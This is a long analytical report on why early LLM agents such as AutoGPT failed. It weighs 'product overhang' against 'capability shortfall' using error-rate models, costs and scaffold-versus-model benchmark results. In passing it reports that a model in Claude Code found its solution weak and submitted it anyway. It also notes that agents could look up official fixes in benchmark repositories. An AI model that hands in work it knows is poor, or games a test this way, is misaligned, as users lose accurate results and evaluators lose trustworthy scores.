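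Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's paper prints 6.25%, but that doesn't follow from his squaring rule. People may be better at repairing mistakes, but the curve also combines people of different skill, which Ord points out could produce the same shape.

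In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord writes that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton changed his mind. He now thinks agents become less likely to fail per minute as they get further into a task, so they do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes that conclusion. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right on hard tasks and 99% on easy ones, and half the tasks of every length are hard. Its average success rate is 63% over 10 steps and 31% over 50. If the failure rate per step were the same on all tasks, a 63% success rate over 10 steps would drop to about 10% over 50. The agent therefore appears to become more reliable as it works, but its reliability doesn't change during any task. The effect arises because almost all of its successes at 50 steps are on easy tasks.

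Zhao compared repeated runs of the same task instead. For five leading models in METR's first data release, the results suggest that the failure rate is neither constant nor falling, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, so it is still unclear how the failure rate changes. Direct tests of longer and longer tasks mostly support the simple formula as an approximation. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a constant proportional decline fit best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

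In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired each five-letter word with a number. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out a step incorrectly.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy per turn also dropped as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the transcript with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the context caused part of the decline. Accuracy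 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

The tendency of one error to make later ones more likely matters only for agents that can recover, since otherwise the first error has already ruined the task. It makes these agents less reliable just when they need to repair something. Suppose it lowers the share of errors that an agent fixes from 80% to 50%. In the earlier example, per-step reliability would then fall from 0.99 to 0.975, and success over 50 steps would fall from 61% to 28%. A transcript full of failed commands may have made AutoGPT worse at recovering in a similar way, though nobody has tested this on the GPT-4 of 2023.

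Larger models had the same weakness. Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did not, and they could also complete far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four steps, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues tested addition, and models can fail in many other ways when working with a web page or a codebase. But a scaffold could do little to improve performance on their task, so the results are good evidence that at least part of the 2023 failure came from the models.

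### What a run cost

Failed runs cost money too. Suppose an AutoGPT run takes 50 steps, each with a 6,000-token prompt of instructions and history and a 500-token reply. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, each step costs 18 cents for the input and 3 cents for the output, so the whole run costs $10.50.

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, about one 50-step run in 13 succeeds, so the user pays about $137 for each finished task. At 99%, the user would pay about $17. These figures assume that failed runs also take 50 steps and that someone can tell good results from bad at no cost. Neither assumption held for most people who left AutoGPT running, since a loop could go on for much longer than 50 steps.

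Some later agents were also expensive to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best score of 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions, by an agent with Claude Opus 4. The run cost $666, or about $4 per question and $6 per correct answer. An agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122. AutoGPT's high running costs made its failures more annoying, but people might have paid them for an agent that usually finished the job.

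### What became of the two projects

Both projects survived the loss of interest but changed a great deal. Nakajima moved the original BabyAGI to an archive in September 2024 and gave its name to a different experiment, a framework for an agent that builds itself by writing and storing its own functions.

Significant Gravitas, which had promised a fully autonomous AI in March 2023, later turned AutoGPT into a platform on which users assemble agents from ready-made blocks. It kept the original program as AutoGPT Classic. On the platform, a user might connect a block that reads new posts on a website to one that asks a language model for a summary and one that sends an email. The language model fills in the parts that need language, but the user does much of the planning by deciding the order of the steps, which makes this a workflow in Schluntz and Zhang's terms.

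## Product overhang and capability shortfall as explanations

By the end of 2023, GPT-4 was clearly unreliable in the scaffolds people had built for it. It is harder to find out whether a different scaffold would have made it reliable.

### Where the term comes from

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, joined Anthropic in September 2024. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalls a feeling at the company that there was a "product overhang", meaning that nobody has yet built a product that does "something the model is totally capable of doing". He had already used the phrase on Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast, in an episode that the newsletter writer Alastair dates to 17 February 2026. In the transcript, *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he says the model seemed ready for a coding product, but no existing product made use of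 that.

But Cherny also told Platformer that the model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "was not very good yet" and that fancy autocomplete was the best it could do. Taken literally, this describes a capability shortfall rather than an overhang, though he may have meant that no one had got more out of the model. Sonnet came out more than a year after GPT-4, so even if Sonnet had an overhang, GPT-4 may not have had one.

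Cherny says he has the same feeling about today's models. If every model has an overhang, the existence of one can't explain why agents built on GPT-4 disappointed while those built on later models did useful work. For overhang to be the explanation, GPT-4 would have to have been capable of running a useful agent that nobody had yet built.

### Exact definitions

"Totally capable" doesn't specify how often the model has to succeed or at what price. To make the question precise, take one job, one date and one model available on that date. Let *S* be the set of all scaffolds that a programmer could have written by then with existing computers, software and online services. For each scaffold *s* in *S*, let *R*(*s*) be the share of attempts that succeed and *C*(*s*) the average cost of a success. The user needs a success rate of at least *q* and will pay at most *c* per success.

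- The model has a **product overhang** for the job if at least one *s* in *S* has *R*(*s*) ≥ *q* and *C*(*s*) ≤ *c*, but nobody has built it.
- The model has a **capability shortfall** for the job if no *s* in *S* meets both conditions.

Until someone builds an adequate product for a given job, the explanation is either a product overhang or a capability shortfall, but not both. Which one it is can differ from job to job. GPT-4 may have had an overhang for fixing small bugs and a shortfall for running a business.

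The set *S* includes designs that nobody had thought of, because an overhang consists of missing ideas. It excludes designs that rely on later technology. For example, *S* for GPT-4 in April 2023 does not include a program that loads 100,000 tokens of code into the prompt, because the standard version could take in only 8,192.

The same model and scaffold can be good enough for one job but not another, because reliability and cost depend on the job's length. The agent in the earlier cost example got 95% of steps right at 21 cents a step. On a five-step job, it succeeds 77% of the time, and each success costs about $1.36. On a 50-step job, it succeeds 8% of the time, at about $137 per success. A user who needs a 70% success rate and would pay $5 per success can use it for the short job but not the long one. If OpenAI cut its prices by 99%, the long job would become affordable, but the agent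 would still fail 92% of the time.

Users need less reliability from an agent when its work is easy to check. A programmer with good tests can throw away a bad attempt in seconds, while a shopper who receives the wrong storage box has to send it back. Agents therefore don't need to be close to perfect for every job. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) reports, citing Stanford's annual AI Index, that agents still fail about a third of the time on structured benchmarks, although companies now use them in real work.

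Both definitions hold the model's weights fixed. A model has a **post-training overhang** if no scaffold in *S* is good enough with its current weights, but further training with methods already available would give a version that works. For a user in 2023, this was a capability shortfall, because the user could only call GPT-4 as OpenAI had trained it, but OpenAI could have fixed the problem without inventing anything or pretraining a new model.

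There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because ReAct had already shown that training could make a small model a better agent than a much larger one that was only prompted. Outsiders couldn't repeat that experiment on the GPT-4 of April 2023 because OpenAI hadn't released its weights.

### Two thought experiments

A coding scaffold from 2025 can search and edit files, run commands and tests, and shorten the history when it gets too long. If it were connected to the GPT-4 of April 2023, it might not even start. If its instructions and tool descriptions take up 6,000 tokens, about 2,000 of GPT-4's 8,000 are left for the work, and a 300-line file at ten tokens a line needs 3,000. A fair test of the scaffold would therefore let a programmer adapt it to GPT-4, for instance by cutting the instructions, showing files in pieces and adding worked examples of each tool.

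This agent could be given the failing-test job from the beginning of the report, in which repairing the discount function breaks an invoice function elsewhere. If GPT-4 had an overhang for such work, it would correct the sign, read the new failure, find the invoice function and repair that too. If it had a shortfall, the trouble would probably start at the second failure. GPT-4 might undo its first edit, bringing back the first failure, then redo the edit, and keep alternating until the scaffold reaches its limit. The scaffold can put both test results in the prompt every time, but the model has to work out that both functions need to change.

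The opposite experiment would put a 2025 model into the original AutoGPT and change only the model's name in the settings. The agent would still lose old history and have no built-in tests. If the scaffold was the main obstacle in 2023, these defects should ruin long tasks for the new model too, but if GPT-4 was the main obstacle, the old program should become useful. When the birthday planner tries to read a file of the daughter's preferences that doesn't exist, the new model would carry on without it. It could also make up for some of AutoGPT's defects by writing its own tests or keeping notes in a file.

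| | AutoGPT of April 2023 | Coding scaffold of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 of April 2023** | Known result: mostly failure | Overhang predicts useful work; shortfall predicts failure |
| **Model of 2025** | Overhang predicts mostly failure; shortfall predicts mostly useful work | Known result: useful work, at least in programming |

Both explanations fit the two known results, that GPT-4 failed in AutoGPT and that 2025 models succeeded in 2025 scaffolds. Testing GPT-4 in a 2025 scaffold would be more decisive than testing a 2025 model in AutoGPT, because the definitions depend on what GPT-4 could do in the best scaffold available to it. If a 2025 model did well in AutoGPT, a better scaffold might still have made GPT-4 succeed, since either improvement could have been enough by itself. If the 2025 model did badly, an agent may have needed both improvements, in which case GPT-4 had a capability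 shortfall even though AutoGPT was also a bad scaffold.

The formula for repaired errors shows how this can happen. Let the old model get 95% of steps right and the new one 99%. The old scaffold catches no errors and the new scaffold catches half of them. Over 50 steps, the success rates are:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 8% | 28% |
| **New model** | 61% | 78% |

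For a user who needs 25%, the old model had a product overhang, because the new scaffold alone was enough. For a user who needs 50%, the old model had a capability shortfall, and the new model would have been good enough even in the old scaffold. A user who needs 75% had to wait for both the new model and the new scaffold. Two people could agree on all four numbers and still disagree about whether there was an overhang, because one is thinking of a programmer who checks everything and the other of a customer who wants to leave the agent alone until the job is finished.

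This example makes the important simplifying assumption that a scaffold catches the same share of errors with either model. In reality, a failed test only helps if the model understands what went wrong.

### The argument for an overhang

The case for an overhang rests on three premises:

1. By 2025, language models in scaffolds were doing useful work.
2. Those scaffolds are simple programs that people could have written in 2023.
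3. GPT-4 could do the individual steps well enough for such a program to succeed.

If all three are true, a useful agent was possible in 2023 and only the product was missing. The first is hard to dispute, at least for programming. The second has decent support, since Cherny told Platformer that he built his first version in a couple of days. A finished product takes many more days of work, but little of that work requires technology developed after 2023.

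The third premise is the weak one, and the simplicity of later scaffolds doesn't support it, since they may be simple because the models need so little help. Envisioning's *Product overhang* (2026), an online glossary entry, reports that Anthropic deleted 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code when it released Claude Opus 5, because the model now did those things without being told. A glossary isn't a strong source for this, but if the report is right, a weaker model needs a more elaborate scaffold, and the program that would have made GPT-4 useful could have been much harder to write than the ones that work today.

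The simpler the program that the models of 2023 supposedly lacked, the less likely it is that nobody wrote it. People did write simple programs that year, and they failed. METR's agents were even simpler than AutoGPT and had a terminal, as today's coding agents do, but they failed at most of their tasks.

A defender of the overhang can answer that the details of the setup were wrong. AutoGPT's users gave it vague goals, and most of METR's tasks had no test that the agent could run after each step. A dozen small fixes like Schluntz and Zhang's rule about full file paths could well have turned a bad GPT-4 agent into a decent one. But if so, the missing product was a collection of fixes that people had to discover one by one, which is a weaker claim than that anyone could have written it in a weekend.

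### The argument for a shortfall

The opposing argument is that a dependable general agent probably wasn't possible with GPT-4, because nobody built one. Thousands of developers experimented with agents in 2023, and investors were ready to pay whoever succeeded. If such an agent had been possible, one of those developers would probably have found a way to build it.

How convincing this is depends on how likely the search was to miss a good design. Call that probability *m*. Someone who starts out thinking that an overhang and a shortfall are equally likely should, after the search fails, put the probability of an overhang at

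*m* / (1 + *m*).

The probability of an overhang falls from 50% to 9% if the search had a 10% chance of missing a workable design, but only to 33% if the search had a 50% chance of missing one.

There are good reasons to think *m* was not small. Many developers copied AutoGPT or BabyAGI, so their attempts were not independent. Many of them also used GPT-3.5, and most users lost interest within months. Even specialists can overlook a simple design. Anthropic wanted a coding product, but according to Cherny, no one there thought it would be in a terminal.

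Testing takes time too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra restates his idea that developers of a product such as a travel-booking agent have to try it in real conditions to find failures they can learn from. They must wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects. A workable GPT-4 agent could therefore have been in the set *S* even if no developer who started in April and gave up in July had enough time to build it.

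### Narrow agents that worked in 2023

The failed search was for a general agent. Some researchers who built GPT-4 agents for one kind of work did much better.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make better and better tools. GPT-4 received only text about the character's surroundings and belongings, and wrote short programs to control the character. The scaffold ran each program and returned any errors, and GPT-4 had up to four rounds to get the program right. A separate call to GPT-4 then checked whether the task was complete. The scaffold saved programs that passed in a library for later use, and used another prompt to choose a new task of suitable difficulty.

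The study compared this scaffold with its own Minecraft adaptation of AutoGPT's loop, which also ran on GPT-4. Both received the game state and any error messages.

| | AutoGPT loop | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of prompting to reach a wooden tool | 92 | 6 |
| Rounds to reach an iron tool | 135 | 21 |
| Runs that reached a diamond tool | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Attempts at new tasks in a new world that succeeded | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

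This is strong evidence that AutoGPT's design left some of GPT-4's ability unused. The library explains only part of the difference, because Voyager without it still succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts at new tasks, while AutoGPT with it succeeded in 4. The check after each attempt seems to have mattered more. When Wang and colleagues removed it, Voyager discovered 73% fewer kinds of items. AutoGPT users had also tried asking the model to review its own proposals, but Voyager's check used the state of the game after the program had run, which showed whether the new tool was there.

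The model mattered as well. Voyager found 5.7 times as many kinds of items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did. Minecraft is also a forgiving environment for an agent. Voyager received exact reports of what its character owned, ready-made functions handled basic actions such as mining and crafting, and a failed attempt wasted little more than a call to GPT-4. Each comparison also rests on only three runs, and Voyager's developers, who were trying to outperform AutoGPT, built the version of it that they tested.

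Chemistry leaves less room for error. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, in which GPT-4 had four commands, for searching the web, running Python code, consulting technical documentation and carrying out experiments. The researchers gave it a liquid-handling robot, a set of chemicals and the task of performing two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which use a palladium catalyst to join carbon-based molecules.

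Coscientist looked up the reactions, picked suitable chemicals, calculated the amounts and wrote a program for the robot. The heating and shaking unit had come out after GPT-4's training data ended, and the program used the wrong name for one of its functions. Coscientist consulted the documentation and corrected the name, and the program ran. AutoGPT's users rarely saw this kind of recovery from an error. A chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

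People moved the plates of chemicals by hand but made none of the decisions. In another task, Coscientist had to identify three colors from measurements of light, and it needed a hint to consider how colors absorb light. Boiko and colleagues mostly present demonstrations rather than success rates over many attempts, so their work shows that GPT-4 could run such an experiment but not how reliably it could do so.

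A third agent, ChemCrow, supports the same conclusion. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) equipped GPT-4 with 18 expert-designed tools, and the agent planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, human evaluators gave ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10, compared with 4.79 for GPT-4 without the tools.

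GPT-4 therefore had abilities in 2023 that AutoGPT didn't bring out, and experts could use them by choosing a narrow field and building good tools and checks for it. This makes a product overhang, as defined above, likely for some narrow jobs. It doesn't show the same for general agents, because much of the success came from knowledge of chemistry or Minecraft that the researchers had built into the scaffold, and someone who types "grow my business" into AutoGPT hasn't supplied anything comparable.

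### Unhobbling, reliability and the wider debate

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that models have large unused abilities. His essay series *Situational Awareness* forecast progress by adding up growth in computing power, improvements in algorithms and "unhobbling", which would take models "from chatbot to agent". Unhobbling means removing the limits that, by default, keep models from using abilities they already have.

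Unhobbling covers much more than product overhang. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* uses the term for scaffolding and access to tools, but also for larger context windows, training on human feedback and other post-training. Success with a better scaffold for the same GPT-4 would show that there was a product overhang. Success from further training would instead show a post-training overhang, and a larger context window can require changes to the model itself. Aschenbrenner expected progress from all of these, and useful agents did follow. But his forecast would have come true whichever of them contributed most, so its success doesn't show what GPT-4 lacked.

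Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the work that comes after a model exists. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method from developing products and from their spread through society. It counts language models as an invention and an AI code editor as a product. In his slides, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful. He and Kapoor also distinguish reliability from capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time.

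That distinction explains why both sides can cite the same demonstration. Coscientist's successful reaction proves capability, but a product also needs reliability. If no 2023 scaffold could have made GPT-4 reliable, the model had a capability shortfall by the definition used here, however good its best runs were. The product gap that Narayanan describes fits either explanation, because developers may spend years uncovering abilities the model has or working around ones it lacks.

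METR's comparison of failed runs had found a newer model much better than GPT-4 at changing course after a mistake, but in late 2024 the evidence could easily have seemed to favor an overhang. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, responded to news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Willison (2024) recommended the essay and noted the lack of a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. If models had really stood still, better products would almost have to explain the useful agents that followed. However, the worry was about making models larger and training them on more data, and it didn't rule out progress from post-training.

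People concerned with AI risk have argued about the same question on the forum LessWrong, because hidden abilities could make a safety test misleading. One side holds that AI is in an overhang and that people consistently underestimate it. They argue that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still improves results enormously, and that more advanced techniques improve them even more. To find out what a model can do, a safety tester would therefore have to be better at drawing out its abilities than everyone who will work with it over the next several years. They also point out that METR doesn't build coding agents as a business, so its results may understate what a company such as Cursor could achieve with the same model.

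A critic in that exchange replied that METR had worked hard on its scaffolds and gained little compared with waiting six months for the AI companies' next round of post-training. The critic also doubted that the best scaffold from three years later would help more than those six months. This informed judgment concerns benchmarks like METR's and may not apply to products, whose users also care about speed, cost and how easily they can step in. The same critic was more open to the idea of a post-training overhang, and saw the rise of reasoning models as evidence of one.

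## Experiments that exchange models and scaffolds

Many experiments have kept either an agent's model or its scaffold fixed and changed the other. On programming tasks, replacing a weak model with a strong one has raised scores more than any change of scaffold. But when the models are about equally strong, the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model, and sometimes more.

Much of this evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with known flaws.

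### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real problem reports about open-source software on GitHub. The agent receives the report and the code as it was just before the developers fixed the problem, and has to fix it. The graders then run the tests that came with the developers' fix. The agent never sees these tests, so it can't keep editing until they pass.

SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks from the full set of 2,294. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers took part in the selection. Three developers checked each task for a clear description and fair tests. All the tasks come from 12 Python projects, and Willison counted 231 from one of them, the web framework Django.

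Despite this checking, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors. A task's tests may require a detail missing from the report, so a correct fix fails, or they may be too weak, so a wrong fix passes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. The code given to agents used to include the project's later history, where an agent could look up the official fix. Models may also have memorized popular projects and their fixes during training.

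These flaws make small differences between high scores meaningless. Memorization could also favor newer models, whose training data are more recent, so part of any rise in scores over time may not reflect skill.

Dan and colleagues tried to remove such problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. They repaired or discarded 480 of its 731 tasks, cut the agents off from the internet and graded every fix in a clean copy of the software. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, still solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. It can't have looked up the answers during the test, but it may have memorized some, because the official fixes are older than the model.

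### One scaffold with many models

The team behind SWE-bench wanted to compare models without differences between scaffolds getting in the way. It wrote mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple ReAct loop. The core of the program is about 100 lines long, and the model has one tool, a terminal. SWE-bench (2025) prints the code in a post about GPT-5. In outline:

```
transcript = [instructions, problem report]
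repeat until 250 steps or $3 are used up:
    reply = model(transcript)
    if reply does not contain exactly one command:
        add an error message to the transcript
    else:
        output = run the command
        if the command was "submit": stop
        add reply and output to the transcript
```

If an output is longer than 10,000 characters, the program passes on only the first and last 5,000 and advises the model to try a command that prints less. The instructions recommend that the model first read the relevant code, then write a script that reproduces the problem, edit the code, run the script again and finally try unusual cases. mini-SWE-agent has no vector database, no separate planning step and no second call to the model to review the first. It is far simpler than AutoGPT, which has 7,300 lines.

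Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran 84 models released in 2025 or 2026 in this scaffold. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) also sorts the tasks by how long the fix would take a person. The table shows a few of the models.

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 7.8% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |
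| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The scaffold is the same in every row, so it can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 97%. The stronger models also gained most on the long tasks. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, the score rose by 14 percentage points on the shortest tasks and by 64 on tasks of one to four hours. Higher per-step reliability would produce this pattern.

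Changes to mini-SWE-agent itself could account for a few points of difference. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 uses the models' built-in format for tool requests. But independent runs agree fairly well. In February 2026, Willison reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench's own leaderboard, close to the 76.4% that Vals AI measured.

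Anthropic's models improved similarly in a slightly richer scaffold. In 2024 Anthropic gave an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a terminal and a tool for viewing and editing files. It built this scaffold on SWE-agent, the larger program that mini-SWE-agent is named after, and let the model choose the order of its steps. The agent solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, up from the previous record of 45%. Claude Opus 4 later reached 73.2% on the public leaderboard with similar tools.

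Anthropic also compared the runs with those of its older models. It found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often and tried several solutions instead of getting stuck on the same mistake. METR had noticed the same improvement between GPT-4 and a newer model.

In these comparisons, the effect of switching models reflects every difference between them, including any training in using a terminal. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish a shortfall that only a new, larger model could fix from one that more post-training of the existing model could have fixed. They also provide no direct evidence about GPT-4, which Vals AI did not test.

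GPT-4 would have struggled with mini-SWE-agent because its standard context window held only 8,192 tokens. An output of 10,000 characters takes up roughly 2,500 tokens, so three outputs of that length and the instructions would fill the window. GPT-4 would also have been too expensive. Claude Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task on average, at a cost of $1.29, and the same number of tokens would have cost at least $32 at GPT-4's 2023 prices. A GPT-4 agent would have needed a scaffold that used less text, and a research team built one in 2024.

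### One model with many scaffolds

John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published *SWE-agent* in 2024. They suspected that a terminal made for people is a poor interface for a language model, so they designed commands for the model. A file viewer showed about 100 lines at a time, searches returned short lists, and an editor rejected any change that left the code with a syntax error. They tested these commands with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 with a much larger context window.

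On 300 SWE-bench tasks, the agent solved 18% with the new commands and 11% with an ordinary terminal. It used the same model both times, with no additional training. Guo and colleagues regard this as the first experimental demonstration that interface design matters.

The result supports both sides of the dispute about GPT-4. A good scaffold drew on ability that a plain one had left unused, which is evidence of an overhang. But the agent still failed on more than four in five tasks, even with a stronger model than the GPT-4 of April 2023. A programmer who can use an agent that succeeds 15% of the time would say that GPT-4 Turbo had a product overhang until SWE-agent appeared, but one who needs success half the time would still have no usable agent.

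Davidson and colleagues had collected similar evidence in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measured each improvement by how much extra pretraining would have raised a model's scores by the same amount. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who summarize the study, some techniques were equivalent to using 10 to 100 times as much computing power. One of them, a scaffold called LATS, was equivalent to about 10 times as much. This was good evidence that scaffolds could greatly improve the benchmark scores of the models available then, though such gains don't mean that an agent is reliable enough for a product.

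Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published scores on SWE-bench Verified range from 33.6% to 53.6% across different scaffolds. Some of that range probably comes from the model rather than the scaffold, because Anthropic released an upgraded version under the same name. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a wider range from a study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which the model scored 33% when testers made little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% when they made a great deal of effort.

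Epoch AI's own scores also rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold and reran important models. It improved the test environment and raised the token limits at the same time, so the scaffold may explain only part of the increase.

### Commercial scaffolds against simple loops

If better scaffolds were the main reason that agents became useful, Claude Code and Codex should beat a plain loop with the same model. METR tested this in February 2026 by measuring time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own scaffold, Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one call to the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. The program then carries out only the highest-rated action.

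Time horizons are estimated from a limited number of tasks, so chance can affect the comparison. To measure this effect, METR used the bootstrap, a method that draws many new samples at random from the existing results, and compared the scaffolds in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR's earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements either.

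METR worried that Claude Code might have run out of tokens, so it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. In Codex, METR used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for that scaffold. METR thought GPT-5-Codex might do better but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

A more serious limitation is that METR tested Claude Code and Codex without a user, though both normally have one. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good and submitted it anyway. A user could have told it to try again. The tests are good evidence that the commercial scaffolds don't help a model work alone for longer, but they didn't measure whether the scaffolds are better for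 working with a person, which is what most customers pay for.

Vals AI also ran two models in commercial scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
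| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

The simple loop solved more tasks with both models, but Claude Code and Codex cost at most half as much and finished in about a quarter of the time. A programmer waiting for the result might accept a slightly lower success rate for those savings.

Dan and colleagues obtained a similar result with three open-weight models. They ran each in mini-SWE-agent and in two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, that add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the share of the 642 SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved.

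| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The special tools made little difference to the two stronger models. Inkling, the weakest of the three, did clearly worse in Pi than in the other two scaffolds. Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in Pi (1.3 million) as in mini-SWE-agent (2.6 million), with little difference in its success rate. With all three models, runs that tested the code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. A scaffold could require this testing, but these models often did it without being forced to.

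### Cases in which the scaffold mattered more

Other researchers have found much larger differences between scaffolds. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does, provided that the models are about equally capable. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models in the same standard scaffold, SEAL, scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL but 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, nearly twice the range among the six models.

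Zhang and colleagues also quote results from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* on a shorter version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same switch. The general-purpose scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. Evidently a strong model can do badly in a scaffold that doesn't suit the task, so AutoGPT's design could have held GPT-4 back a good deal.

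Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, looked more closely at how this happens. In their test, CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code and data. The corrected version has 39 tasks. An agent may have to install old software, repair a broken script, run the analysis and report a number from one of the figures.

| Model | Its maker's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
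|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |

In CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for this test, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by almost 49 points. In their makers' own scaffolds, GPT-5.4 was ahead by one task. Some reasoning settings varied between scaffolds, which may account for some of the differences. But GPT-5.4 had the same setting in Codex and CORE-Agent, and it still scored about 44 points lower in CORE-Agent.

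Two differences in the run records may explain this. Often, an agent could either calculate the answer with the paper's code or read it from a picture of the figure. GPT-5.4 read the picture in 1% of its Codex runs and 56% of its CORE-Agent runs. When an agent read the picture after giving up on the code, it was right only about half the time. With Codex, the agent also tended to repair the specific fault in a script, which led to a correct answer 95% of the time across all scaffolds. With CORE-Agent, it more often rewrote the analysis from scratch, which worked 68% of the time.

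The same model behaved differently depending on the tools and instructions around it. Claude Opus 4.5 got the same score in OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds, and so did GPT-5.4. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

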